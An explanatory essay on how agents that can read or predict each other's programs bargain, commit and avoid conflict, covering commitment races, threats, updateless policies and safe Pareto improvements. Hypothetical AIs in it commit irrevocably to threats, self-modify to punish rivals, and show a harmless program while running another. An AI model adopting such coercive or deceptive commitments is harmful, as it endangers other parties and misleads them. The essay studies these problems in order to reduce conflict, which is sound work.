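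If A submits a program that always attacks, it catches B's simulating program unprepared 1% of the time. A would then expect 0.99 × 0.48 + 0.01 × 0.60, or about 0.481, which is much less than the 0.58 it gets from the deal.

Simulation is easier than searching for proofs, but Cooper and colleagues find that it can't enforce every outcome the folk theorem allows, even between two players. With three players, every simulation tends to start almost two more, so the process may never end. The exact-copy program can support any outcome above the security levels, but only if the players have already agreed on every character of its code. More tolerant programs need less prior agreement, but at least those that use simulation support fewer outcomes.

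### Building a successor together

All of this assumes that the program an agent shows is the one it will run. An agent could show a harmless program while a different one controls its army. Tim Freeman suggested that an agent could prove what its source code is by agreeing to be replaced. Both agents watch as a new machine is built to run the stated program, and the old agent then gives the machine all its resources and shuts down.

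Dai adapted Freeman's proposal to mergers. The agents build and check a successor that runs the program they agreed on, then both hand it their resources and shut down.

At the last step, one agent might hand over its resources while the other keeps its own. To guard against this, Dai proposes writing the agents' fallbacks into the successor. If only one agent transfers its resources, the successor behaves exactly as that agent would have done without a deal. It carries out the agreement only if both transfer. Suppose the agreement gives B 0.42 of the stock. If B holds back after A has transferred, the successor fights as A would have fought, and B expects 0.32. B therefore does better to transfer, and A loses nothing by going first.

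One of Dai's readers doubted the transfer could be so safe. An agent may have allies or servants who still owe it allegiance, so the other agent has to make sure the first has really given up control. Some resources, such as legal privileges or obligations to third parties, can't be handed over piece by piece. Two agents that are far apart may also be unable to watch the same construction. The fallback is also weaker when surprise matters, because the successor must take over A's defences without leaving a gap in which B could attack.

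Dai was trying to make courts unnecessary and accepted that the agents would still have to bargain. If the method works, the assumption behind Nash's cooperative games holds for agents with no authority above them.

### Why merging and reading code reach the same outcomes

Dai conjectured that joint construction could enforce exactly the same agreements as reading each other's code. Benja Fallenstein and Slepnev then worked out a proof by comparing two games.

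In the merger game, each player names a joint plan and a fallback strategy. If both name the same plan, they carry it out, and otherwise each uses its fallback. Fallenstein first showed that programs in the ordinary program game can reproduce any equilibrium of the merger game. Each player submits a program that follows the plan if it meets a copy of itself and uses the fallback if it doesn't.

The converse is also true, but it was harder to show because it seemed that a program might respond to its opponent in ways that a fixed fallback couldn't imitate. Slepnev noticed that the fallback only has to hold the other player to its security level. This is always a sufficient deterrent, because each player gets at least its security level in every equilibrium of the program game. Otherwise, it would submit a different program.

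However, Fallenstein then found that the program game was stronger than they had thought. Players can coordinate on a lottery by attaching random numbers to their programs and adding them up, as the two firms did. The merger game as first defined had no way to do this. The fix was to let players name a lottery over joint actions as their plan, since a successor could toss a coin. With that change, both games support exactly the feasible outcomes that give each player at least its security level.

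Because of this result, we can treat two agents that run matching programs as one successor running in two places, and Dai argued that the single machine is simpler to think about. However, the proof covers only which outcomes are possible in equilibrium. It assumes a game that the players know in advance and leaves out the effort of checking programs or machines. Separate copies would also need ways to recognise each other and stay coordinated when something unexpected happened.

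### Cooperation without contact

Agents that can't exchange programs or build anything together may still be able to predict each other because they think alike. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) illustrates this with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people must each choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates earns $2 for each of the other 19 players, and a player who defects earns $5 for themselves. Each player gets $38 if everyone cooperates and $5 if everyone defects.

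Under causal decision theory, each player chooses the action with the best effects. One player's choice has no effect on the others', so the theory recommends defecting, which brings an extra $5 whatever the others do. Under evidential decision theory, each player chooses the action it would most like to learn it had chosen. If the other players are exact copies, a player can expect them all to choose as it does, so the theory recommends cooperating. It can also recommend cooperating when the players are less similar. If cooperating makes a player think each of the others is 20 percentage points more likely to cooperate, its expected winnings rise by 0.2 × $38 = $7.60, more than the $5 it gives up.

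Suppose A and B can't read each other's programs, but each thinks there is a probability *c* that the other will make the same choice. By evidential reasoning, keeping the deal is worth 0.58*c* + 0.36(1 − *c*) to A, and attacking is worth 0.48*c* + 0.60(1 − *c*). Keeping the deal is better for A if *c* is above about 0.71, and the threshold for B is the same.

A causal decision theorist would object that either B has decided to attack or it hasn't. If it has, attacking gives A 0.48 instead of 0.36, and if it hasn't, attacking gives A 0.60 instead of 0.58. A can use its similarity to B to infer what kind of opponent it probably faces, but choosing peace can't make B more peaceful. The evidential theorist replies that if B thinks as A does, A can't sensibly count on B's cooperation while planning to attack.

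Philosophers have not settled this dispute. The best-known test case is Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor has put a large sum in a closed box only if it predicted that you would turn down a smaller sum in plain view. Oesterheld cites a survey of professional philosophers in which about 30% would take both the box and the visible sum, and 20% would take only the box. He finds the case against causal decision theory more convincing.

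The two theories disagree less if the agents can commit in advance. Suppose someone will copy you tonight, and you will play Hofstadter's game against your copies tomorrow. If you are a causal decision theorist, you have a reason to commit today to cooperating, because your copies will inherit the commitment. This doesn't help agents that became similar before either had thought of committing.

Knowing too much about the other agent can undermine this kind of cooperation. Oesterheld imagines a postal worker who reads the players' answers and reliably tells each of them that 18 of the other 19 will defect. A player then learns nothing more about the others from its own choice, so it defects, as does almost everyone else. Players would also defect if told that everyone else was cooperating. In a program game, by contrast, A can know exactly what B's program will do and still have a reason to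 keep the deal, because B's action depends on A's program. Oesterheld proposes that players adopt a policy of cooperating before they hear the prediction and stick to it afterwards.

He thinks that people on Earth rarely resemble each other closely enough for the argument to matter, since they usually have better evidence about what others will do. He applies it instead to a very large universe, most of which we can never affect. If one agent's cooperation raises the probability that each of a billion distant agents will cooperate by one percentage point, it can expect ten million more of them to cooperate.

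### What distant agents would have to agree on

Similarity is a clear guide only when the agents' situations are alike. Oesterheld considers three players who own different amounts of strawberry and vanilla cake and like the flavours to different degrees. They can send each other cake but can't communicate. Many exchanges would benefit all three, but it is unclear how much vanilla a player who sends a slice of strawberry should expect in return.

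Oesterheld argues that such agents should all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities, without giving extra weight to their own. Suppose two agents in similar positions can each either gain 10 or give the other 11. If each counts the other's utility at 80% of its own, it values giving at 8.8 and takes the 10. With equal weights, both would have got 11. Oesterheld said he had no formal proof that biased weights are always wasteful, but Treutlein later proved this for cases like Alice and Bob's.

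The agents must then find the same weights without talking. One option is to rescale each utility function so that its worst outcome has value 0 and its best has value 1, then add them up. Oesterheld objected that this could make a millionaire devote half her resources to a beggar's goals and get little in return. He preferred weights that give everyone equal gains from the compromise, though comparing those gains again requires a common unit. He also saw promise in scaling each agent's utility by how much it varies, the method Treutlein rejected.

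Treutlein suggests that distant agents might instead converge on the Nash solution as a focal point. It follows from a few plausible axioms and from several models of haggling, and its formula is simple enough that many civilisations might find it early. He also prefers how it treats agents with the same goals. Suppose three players, two of whom share a utility function, are dividing a gain of 1 between the shared goal and the third player's goal. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives the shared goal half, as if only one player held it, whereas the Nash solution gives it two thirds.

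Some of his evidence is weak, as he partly admits. His searches found over ten times as many papers on bargaining models for the Nash solution as for its rival, but Nash published first and is more famous. We can infer little from these counts about what a civilisation without John Nash would discover. An agent that would do better under another rule may also find that rule's axioms more natural.

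Similar reasoning doesn't have to lead to the Nash solution. Treutlein studies dependency equilibria, in which every action an agent might take is the best one given what it would then expect the others to do. He proves that any outcome better for everyone than an ordinary equilibrium can be a dependency equilibrium. In the war example, this again allows every division between 0.48 and 0.68.

### Choosing among enforceable deals

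Whichever method A and B use, they need to know which deal to enforce. Suppose A submits a program that keeps the peace only with an exact copy of itself and gives A 0.60, while B's program is the same except that it gives A 0.58. Although both agents can read the programs perfectly, the texts don't match, so both programs attack, and the agents fight a war over a fiftieth of the stock. Programs that could renegotiate before punishing might avoid this, but they would still need some way to choose the new terms.

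Choosing is easier if utility is transferable, because the agents can first make the total as large as possible and then argue only about how to share it. Slepnev used this in an algorithm that he called Freaky Fairness, for any number of players that can read each other's source code. It works in four steps:

1. Calculate the security level of every possible group of players, meaning the most that the group can guarantee itself in total.
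2. Check which of the other players are running an exact copy of the algorithm.
3. If all of them are, play the outcome with the highest total and share it according to the Shapley value.
4. If any of them are not, help to hold those players' combined payoff down to their group's security level.

We find the Shapley value by imagining that the players join a group one at a time and crediting each with the amount by which it raises the group's security level. Each player's share is the average of these amounts over every possible order. If A joins first, it gets 0.48. If it joins second, it raises the security level from 0.32 to 1 and gets 0.68. Its average is 0.58, the same as under the Nash solution.

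Slepnev claimed that no player or group of players could gain by abandoning the algorithm. *Freaky unfairness*, a reply to his post, gives a counterexample. Three players each nominate one player, who may be themselves, and anyone with at least two nominations wins $300. A player acting alone can't guarantee itself anything, but any two can guarantee themselves the whole prize by nominating the same person. The Shapley value gives each player $100. If one player deviates, the other two share the prize and leave it with nothing. But two players can deviate together and take $150 each, whatever the third does.

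No other way of sharing the money would help, because deterring every pair would require giving each pair at least $300. The three pairs would then total at least $900, which counts every player twice, so the players would need at least $450 between them, and there is only $300. In cooperative game theory, such a game is said to have an empty core, meaning that every possible division gives some group a reason to break away. Slepnev accepted the objection. The algorithm is still an ordinary equilibrium, because no single player gains by leaving it, but the discussion under the reply describes it as "one of infinitely many".

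Two agents don't have this problem, because together they can always get at least the sum of what they can guarantee separately. But they still have to choose what the algorithm measures. Suppose B can burn most of the stock. A's security level is then 0.20 and B's is 0.32, so Freaky Fairness gives A 0.44. A might prefer an otherwise identical program based on the coco value, which gives A 0.55 because it also counts B's loss from the fire. If each agent submits the program that gives it more, neither program detects a copy of itself. A's program then fights and B's burns the stock, leaving A with 0.20 and B with 0.10.

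## Commitments and unfair demands between predictors

Programs that keep the peace only with exact copies of themselves can fight over trivial differences. To avoid this, a player could submit a program that predicts the other program's demand and adapts to it, but this flexibility can hurt the player, as a simple game shows. Two programs read each other, and each names a whole number of dollars. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the amount their program named. Otherwise, both get nothing.

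Suppose that A's program works out what B's will name and makes the best reply. It names 5 against a program that always names 5, and 1 against a program that always names 9. No other answer would earn more in either case. But if B knows that A will submit this program, B does best to submit the one that always names 9. The table gives A's payoff first and assumes that two adaptive programs settle on 5 each:

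| | B always names 5 | B always names 9 | B adapts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A always names 5 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| A always names 9 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 9, 1 |
| A adapts | 5, 5 | 1, 9 | 5, 5 |

Whichever of these programs B submits, A gets at least as much by adapting as by always naming 5. But if B can see A's program before choosing its own, A gets 5 by always naming 5 and only 1 by adapting. The program that always names 9 makes no predictions, but it wins against the adaptive program because it is easy to predict and never lowers its demand.

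### The advantage of committing first

The economist Thomas Schelling analysed many cases in which people gain by limiting their own options or knowledge. Suppose two parachutists land far apart in the mountains and have to meet. If one has a radio that can send but not receive, he can announce where he is and stay there, so the other has to do all the walking. A parachutist whose radio works both ways therefore has a reason to break the receiver. Similarly, a driver in a game of Chicken can win by throwing the steering wheel out of the window while the other driver is watching.

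Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that agents who care only about consequences can end up racing to make such commitments. These agents give in to credible threats because they don't care how their options came about, and they make threats when they expect them to work. The first to commit can therefore control what the other does. If A predicts B's commitment before making its own, B has in effect committed first, even if nobody has built B yet.

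Each agent therefore has a reason to commit before it looks at the other. Suppose that A can bind itself to demand either 0.58 or 0.66 of the stock, and that incompatible demands lead to war. B may adapt to either demand, or it may already have bound itself to demand 0.42, which is compatible only with A's lower demand. If *q* is the probability that B will adapt, the higher demand is worth 0.66*q* + 0.48(1 − *q*) to A. This is more than 0.58 if *q* is above 5/9, or about 0.56.

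B faces the same threshold when choosing between 0.42 and 0.50. So if each thinks the other is 60% likely to adapt, both make the higher demand. The demands add up to 1.16, so they fight. Each made the best choice given what it believed. They could have avoided the war by reading each other's code, but an agent that reads first and then adapts gives up its chance to make the other adapt. A more destructive war would make them more cautious. If it destroyed the whole stock, A would need to be at least 88% sure that B would adapt to make the higher demand.

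The agents might cause a war by trying to protect themselves. In Kokotajlo's example, two AIs think briefly about game theory and then modify themselves to resist and punish bullies. One considers it bullying to demand more than the Nash solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. When they meet many years later, neither can back down.

Intelligent agents may not think for longer before committing, even if they foresee this. They would all benefit from learning more first, but each would benefit from committing a little earlier than the others. Kokotajlo compares their situation to the centipede game, in which players take turns choosing whether to end the game or let a shared prize grow, and each does best by ending it just before the other would.

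Another objection is that people rarely carry out devastating threats. Kokotajlo replies that an artificial agent could make a lifelong commitment just by changing its code, and prove it to others more easily than a person could. It might also care less about its reputation, or be harder to retaliate against. He is not certain the problem is big, but thinks the stakes justify much more work on it.

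### Ignoring threats as a policy

Some decision theorists answer that a rational agent wouldn't give in to the program that always names 9. Under updateless decision theory, an agent follows the policy that would have looked best before it learned anything about its situation. Suppose a reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the predictor asks you for $100. If it lands tails, the predictor gives you $1,000, but only if it predicts you would have paid after heads. Once you have seen heads, paying only costs you $100. But before the toss, the policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $450, so an updateless agent pays.

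Functional decision theory often gives similar advice. It treats a decision as the output of a procedure that a predictor may also be running, so an agent should choose as if its choice also determined what the predictor expects. *Ultimatum Game* (Yudkowsky, 2016) discusses theories of this kind, calling them logical decision theory.

He applies them to a game in which a proposer offers a division of $10 and a responder accepts or refuses it. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who follows causal decision theory accepts $1 because $1 is better than nothing, and a proposer who knows this offers $1. A responder who follows logical decision theory can adopt a policy of refusing anything below $9. If the proposer follows causal decision theory and simulates this responder, it discovers the policy and offers $9.

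The same reasoning supports ignoring threats. B has no reason to adopt its scorched-earth plan if it can predict that A will fight regardless. *Factors of extortion scenarios* gives a related reason why many people feel they shouldn't give in to extortion, which is that giving in encourages others to extort you, while successful bargaining doesn't encourage anyone to harm you.

However, the policy protects A only if B can predict it. If B can't read A's code, it might threaten to burn the stock unless A lets it have 0.80. B gets 0.80 if A gives in and 0.10 if A doesn't, compared with 0.42 from an ordinary Nash deal, so the threat is worth making if B thinks A is more than 46% likely to give in. B may think so because other agents that it can't distinguish from A often give in. A, which never gives in, can then end up in a war that is worth only 0.20 to it.

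A's refusal also can't prevent the threat if B has already committed to a plan it can't withdraw. Each agent wants a policy that doesn't depend on the other's, because the other will then have to adapt.

Defenders answer that A should still refuse if B made the commitment to influence agents like A. Otherwise, everyone would have a reason to make themselves unable to back down. Yudkowsky argues that if you meet a robot that refuses any offer below $9, and you believe somebody designed it that way, you should offer $9 with a probability of at most 55%, so that the robot gets no more than $4.95 on average. But you shouldn't reject a field of grain because it gives you an "unfair" harvest, since nobody planned the harvest to exploit you.

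This means A has to know why B is inflexible, which B has a reason to hide. B could send a representative who has no authority to discuss terms, as some companies use customer service staff to turn away complaints. The representative may look to A as inflexible as a boulder rolling down a hill.

The agents also need to agree on what counts as a threat. A bank that says it will repossess a house if the owner stops paying the mortgage isn't making a threat in the relevant sense, because repossession is how the bank recovers its money. It passes the earlier test, since the bank would repossess even if it knew the owner would ignore the warning. By that test, ordinary war isn't a threat either, but the scorched-earth plan is.

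But under this test, a refusal in Yudkowsky's game is also a threat. A responder who refuses $4 gives up $4 only to influence what proposers offer. If the proposer believes it deserves $6, it may see this policy as extortion and offer $4 anyway. The responder can call the low offer exploitation instead, but only by assuming a fair share is more than $4. The agents therefore need some agreement about fairness before a policy of ignoring threats can settle their dispute.

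### Refusing unfair offers at random

When both players follow logical decision theory, neither has an obvious way to commit before the other. Yudkowsky says that nobody has derived a formal solution, but he suggests an informal one. The responder starts with its own idea of a fair division, say $5 each, and sometimes accepts lower offers and sometimes refuses them. If it always accepted them, a proposer that predicted this would always offer less. If it always refused them, two agents whose ideas of fairness differed by a cent would get nothing.

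Instead, the responder refuses low offers just often enough to make them unprofitable. If the proposer keeps $6, the responder accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the proposer expects slightly less than the $5 it would get from a fair offer. The responder expects about 4 × 5/6, or $3.33. Yudkowsky's example of a suitable formula is

probability of accepting = (5/*k*)^1.01

where *k* is the amount the proposer keeps, if this is more than $5. The exponent makes larger demands slightly less profitable:

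| Proposer keeps | Probability of acceptance | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.99 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.98 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.98 | $1.24 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.97 | $0.55 |

In other games, the responder accepts with a probability just below the other agent's fair gain divided by the gain it demands, with both gains measured from the disagreement point. Suppose that in Chicken a fair arrangement is worth 2 to each driver, going straight while the other swerves is worth 5, and a crash is worth −100 to each. If one driver has already bound himself to go straight, the fraction is 102/105, or about 0.971. The other driver can swerve 97% of the time, which leaves the first with an average of 0.97 × 5 − 0.03 × 100 = 1.85, less than the fair 2. The responder can risk conflict less often when conflict would hurt the demanding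 agent more.

Refusing more often than necessary costs the responder money too. A reader of *Probabilistic Negotiation*, a forum post about this rule, asked why the responder shouldn't accept with a probability equal to the square of the share it is offered. This would push the proposer to offer two thirds of the money, but the responder would accept only four times in nine and get $2.96 on average instead of $5.

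The post's author also describes trying the rule at work. He told his boss that he would definitely stay if he got the highest performance rating, but that the probability would drop to 90% for an average rating, 70% for a below-average one and 50% if he was put on an improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a ten-sided die and stayed.

The author's boss didn't see him roll the die. This matters because once a low offer is final, the responder would rather accept it than refuse, so it has a reason to lie about the result. The author offered to use a random number generator that his boss could check, but his boss thought this was unnecessary. Agents that trust each other less would need such a check, or a program bound to act on the result.

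A proposer that can make a second offer can gain by starting with an unfair demand. Suppose it first tries to keep $9, then offers an even split if the responder refuses. It has a 5/9 chance of getting $9 and a 4/9 chance of getting $5, so on average it gets about $7.22 and the responder gets $2.78. The responder can prevent this by refusing to consider a second offer, but it would then miss deals when the proposer had an honest reason to improve its terms, such as learning that it had misjudged its alternatives.

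How often a responder needs to refuse also depends on the other responders the proposer might meet. Yudkowsky considers responders who accept an offer of $3 with probability 0.7, so the proposer expects $4.90. If more than one responder in 14 would instead accept with probability 0.9, a proposer who can't tell them apart expects more than $5. The firmer responders then have to refuse more often to make up for the more lenient ones.

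He suggests that this may partly explain why people refuse low offers more often than his rule requires. In one experiment he cites, people accepted 96% of offers of $5, 79% of offers of $4 and 20% of offers of $1. A proposer would therefore earn $4.80 on average by offering $5, $4.74 by offering $4 and $1.80 by offering $1. But participants with high scores on a test of careful reasoning accepted 92% of the $4 offers, so offering them $4 would earn $5.52 on average. The rule would have required them to refuse more often. The data therefore support the general idea that people make unfair offers less profitable, but don't show that people follow this particular rule.

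### What sincere disagreements cost

The rule gives up some efficiency by design. Armstrong had already shown that bargaining rules that always reach the Pareto frontier can reward agents for lying about their preferences, and Yudkowsky wanted to stay as close to the frontier as possible without rewarding such lies. If a proposer sincerely believes that it deserves $5.01, the responder accepts about 99.8% of the time, so the two together lose only about two cents on average. The average loss rises to about $1.68 if the proposer believes that it deserves $6, and to nearly half of the money if it believes that it deserves $9.

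An earlier version of the idea, in Yudkowsky's *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, didn't use randomness. Two agents play a prisoner's dilemma for four rounds. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. If the second agent defects in just one round and both otherwise cooperate, the first gets 9 and the second gets 14. The first agent should refuse that deal, because an opponent that expected it to accept would never offer anything better.

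Suppose the first agent believes that 12 and 12 would be a fair result, while the second sincerely believes in 11 and 13. Yudkowsky suggests they could settle for something like 10 and 11. By the first agent's standard, both get less than is fair, so the first hasn't rewarded the second for having a self-serving idea of fairness. The same is true by the second agent's standard, and both do better than they would by defecting.

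In the discussion of the post, Armstrong proposed that each agent should get what the other considers fair for it. This would give them 11 and 12, so both would do better than under Yudkowsky's settlement. An agent's claim would affect only the other's payoff, so it would neither gain nor lose by exaggerating. If the second agent claimed that 9 and 14 was fair, it would still get 12, but the first would drop to 9. An agent with even a slight wish to harm the other would therefore exaggerate, and others could threaten to. Yudkowsky's version prevents this by making each agent lose a little when it claims more.

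We can apply both ideas to the earlier dispute in which A insists on 0.60 and B on 0.42. By B's standard, A's fair gain over war is 0.10 and its demand would give it 0.12. B therefore accepts with a probability just below 5/6:

| How they settle the dispute | A expects | B expects | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gives way | 0.48 | 0.32 | 0.20 |
| B refuses at random | 0.58 | 0.387 | 0.033 |
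| Each gets what the other considers fair | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.02 |

Armstrong's method leaves a fiftieth of the stock unused, which is much better than fighting a war over the stock. But A and B must actually leave that part unused. If they expected to split the remainder evenly, A could claim 0.70. A would then get 0.58 and B would get 0.30, and half of the remaining 0.12 would bring A's total to 0.64.

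### Whether a decision theory can choose the outcome

Critics don't deny that these proposals would work if everyone adopted them. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, distinguishes collective action problems from bargaining problems. In a collective action problem, such as a prisoner's dilemma, the agents agree on the outcome they want and only need a way to reach it, which programs that read each other can provide. In a bargaining problem, the agents want different efficient outcomes, and better commitment technology also helps each agent commit to the one it prefers.

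Under what DiGiovanni calls the Fair Policy, an agent makes a fair demand and refuses unfair ones in proportion to their unfairness. He argues that this solves the whole problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt the policy, or if the others respond to it by choosing whatever is best for themselves. A supporter of the policy will find the second assumption hard to defend. A chooses the Fair Policy without adapting to B, because adapting would let B exploit it. B may refuse to adapt for the same reason, and commit to a larger demand in the hope that A is one of the agents that will yield.

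The first assumption requires agents to think alike about bargaining. DiGiovanni doubts that sharing a decision theory would be enough, because two agents can still describe the problem differently, notice different evidence about each other and make different approximations. They also can't simply converge on the most effective method, because which method works best depends on the opponents they expect to meet, and two highly capable agents may have learned to bargain against different populations.

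Some evidence suggests that current AI systems vary in how they divide money. In *How does AI Distribute the pie*, Araujo and Uhlig (2026) tested language models in the Ultimatum Game, the same type of game as the $10 one, varying the stakes and whether the opponent was a human or an AI. Some choices resembled those of a pure profit-maximiser, some resembled human choices, and others gave away large shares. The generous offers reflected the risk that the other player might refuse. However, these models weren't reading each other's code, so the results are only weak evidence of what agents with that ability would do.

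Updatelessness doesn't solve the problem of different expectations. DiGiovanni accepts that it could prevent careless commitments, such as one by an agent that had never heard of a rival bargaining rule. But if two updateless agents both avoid making their demands depend on each other's, they are still playing a simultaneous game of Chicken. Each does best to be aggressive if it initially believes the other is likely enough to yield, and nothing guarantees that their initial beliefs match. In the war example, both could follow the theory perfectly and still demand 0.66 and 0.50.

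An agent may even refuse a procedure designed to prevent such conflicts. In one of Yudkowsky's proposals, each agent lists offers that are increasingly bad for itself and slightly worse for the other, and they move down their lists until they reach a deal they can both accept. DiGiovanni imagines two AIs, Friendly and Clippy, that could use this method. Clippy declines because it thinks Friendly will back down if they don't use it, isn't very afraid of a fight, and expects that Friendly would demand more if the procedure made a damaging fight impossible.

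Friendly could promise to demand no more if Clippy takes part than it would if Clippy declined. To make the promise credible, Friendly would have to prove what it would have demanded if Clippy had declined. That may be harder to verify than an ordinary commitment, because it concerns how Friendly would have reasoned in a situation that never happens.

Defenders of updatelessness reply that updateless agents don't need to avoid information. Such an agent can learn everything about its opponent and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted, so learning shouldn't weaken its position. This is a good answer to the claim that updateless agents must remain ignorant, but the earlier self still has to decide which information should affect its demand. Letting the demand depend on B's commitments helps A avoid a war, but it also gives B a reason to make those commitments. Whether A should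 let its demand depend on them depends on what A initially believes about B.

Yudkowsky's other defence is that fairness can act as a focal point. If most agents refuse unfair demands at random, an agent can't gain by having either an inflated or a modest idea of its fair share. A's demand of 0.66 was attractive only because A expected many opponents to adapt. Against an opponent that follows the random rule, the same demand is worth slightly less than 0.58. So each agent that adopts the rule makes aggressive commitments less profitable for everyone else.

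DiGiovanni partly agrees. He expects fair demands to be more common than aggressive ones because a wider range of agents will accept them, and he thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But he objects to treating this as certain, because agents with unusual values or beliefs might still think the gamble worthwhile. Greater intelligence may not remove the danger, because it helps agents find ways to get a little more than their share as well as ways to cooperate. Similarly, a Go player who improves will beat more people but will find it just as hard to beat an exact copy of themselves.

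*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) argued that superintelligent agents could easily resist each other's influence by not simulating each other until they had committed. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. He still thought his proposal might work for a more limited purpose, which was to stop a small overlap in the agents' demands from leading to disaster when both race to commit.

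## Agreements that help whatever the default outcome would be

Even if A and B can bind themselves to any deal, there may be no division that both prefer to insisting on incompatible demands. Take the earlier case in which A demands 0.66 of the stock, B demands 0.50, and each thinks the other is 60% likely to adapt. A then expects 0.6 × 0.66 + 0.4 × 0.48 = 0.588, and B expects 0.6 × 0.50 + 0.4 × 0.32 = 0.428. These add up to 1.016, which is more than the whole stock, so any division gives at least one of them less than it expects from insisting. Both would turn down the Nash solution of 0.58 and 0.42 and fight.

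A and B agree about the odds of a war, but each misjudges how readily the other will yield, and knowing each other's weapons and payoffs doesn't correct that mistake. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) describes the same obstacle in Chicken, where each driver may expect to go straight while the other swerves. Asking the drivers what they expect doesn't help, because a driver who expects to swerve has a reason to claim the opposite.

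A and B could still agree to change what happens when their demands clash. Suppose they keep their demands but commit to drawing lots for the whole stock instead of fighting, with a 60% chance that A wins it. Powell showed that both prefer such a draw to war. If nothing else changes, both do at least as well as they would without the agreement, whatever they demand, and neither has to revise its opinion of the other.

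### Changing a game without predicting its outcome

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how a game is played that leaves every player at least as well off, however the original would have been played. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) introduced the idea for players who send representatives to play for them. By default, each player tells its representative to play the original game as well as it can. Let Π(*G*) be the outcome the representatives would reach in a game *G*. A new game *G*′ is a safe Pareto improvement on *G* if Π(*G*′) is certain to be at least as good as Π(*G*) by every player's own utility function. The players don't need to know either outcome or assign probabilities to the possible outcomes.

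The hard part is making sure that nothing else changes. If a clash does less damage, representatives may make bolder demands. Oesterheld and Conitzer's solution is to have them bargain as if a clash were still as bad as before.

In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil. Each can demand it or refrain, and can raise an army or not. A country with an army gets 5 against a country without one, which gets −5, so each does better to raise an army whatever the other does. If both raise armies and demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. The countries could instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home, but to treat a clash of demands as though it were that war:

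| Who demands the desert | Payoffs with armies | Payoffs without armies | Payoffs the representatives act on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first country | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second country | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The representatives face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. If the countries would have gone to war, each now gets 1 instead of −3. Otherwise, each gets what it would have got anyway. Each country makes its instructions conditional on the other's, as in a program game, because a country that disarmed alone would lose.

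The argument assumes two things about the representatives. First, they never choose a strictly dominated action, meaning one that is worse than some other action whatever the other player does, and removing such actions doesn't affect how they play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if we can turn one into the other by renaming actions and changing the zero point and unit of each player's utility scale.

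These assumptions establish only that the representatives' choices in the two games match, not whether they would go to war. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that the first assumption becomes implausible if the representatives can make further commitments or play repeatedly. The second assumption leaves out names and context, which matter when people coordinate on focal points. A representative might find it easier to make a demand when no soldiers are involved, even if its payoff from a clash is the same.

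A similar method can redirect threats. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that studies conflict between AI systems, calls it "surrogate goals" in a research agenda. Suppose A adopts the goal of preserving an object it previously considered worthless. A gives in to threats against the object as often as it would to threats against its real interests that would hurt B just as much to carry out. If destroying the object would hurt B slightly less than burning the stock, B does better to threaten the object. B's bargaining position is almost unchanged, but if A refuses, the stock survives.

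### A program that renegotiates

Players can also keep their original demands and renegotiate only if these lead to a bad outcome. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2025) studies programs that do this. Each player assigns probabilities, which may be wrong, to the programs the other might submit, and chooses the program that seems best given those beliefs.

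In the Scheduling Game, two AI assistants arrange a meeting for their principals. If both choose slot 1, the first principal gets 3 and the second gets 1. Slot 2 reverses these payoffs, and slot 3 gives each principal 1. If the assistants choose different slots, there is no meeting and both principals get 0.

Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 will probably submit a program that insists on slot 2 but gives way to any program that always chooses slot 1. Player 1 then does best to submit "always slot 1". If player 2 has the mirror-image belief, it submits "always slot 2", so the players don't meet.

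A renegotiation program contains an ordinary program like these as its default. It also contains a renegotiation function, a rule that replaces some outcomes with others that are at least as good for both players. Its eight lines work as follows:

- Line 1 checks whether the other program is also a renegotiation program.
- If so, line 2 works out what the two defaults would do against each other.
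- Line 3 applies both renegotiation functions to that outcome and checks whether they give the same result.
- If they do, line 4 plays this program's part in the new outcome.
- If they don't, lines 5 and 6 play the action that the default would have played against the other default.
- If the other program isn't a renegotiation program, lines 7 and 8 run the default against it.

Suppose both players put their old programs inside renegotiation programs whose functions substitute slot 3 whenever the old programs would fail to meet. Line 2 computes that the old programs would choose slots 1 and 2. Both functions replace this outcome with slot 3, so both renegotiation programs choose it and each principal gets 1 instead of 0.

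If the other program doesn't renegotiate, or specifies a different replacement, the player's program does what its default would have done. If the replacements match, the new outcome is at least as good for both players as the default outcome. So the player never does worse with such a program than with its default alone, provided that the other program doesn't respond differently because the player's program can renegotiate.

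### How much each player will accept

The two players' functions have to give the same result, so the original dispute can recur. If player 1's function replaces a failed meeting with slot 1 and player 2's replaces it with slot 2, the players still don't meet.

DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore let each program name a set of acceptable replacements. If the sets overlap, a selection rule picks an outcome from the overlap such that no other outcome there is better for both players. For example, player 1 could accept slot 1, which gives (3, 1), and every outcome that gives neither player more than that. Player 2 could do the same with slot 2, which gives (1, 3). The best outcome that the two sets share is (1, 1), so the programs choose slot 3.

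The efficient outcomes in this game are slot 1, slot 2 and lotteries between them. The lowest payoff either player gets in any of these is 1. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, each player is willing to renegotiate at least up to this payoff, so both are sure to get at least 1.

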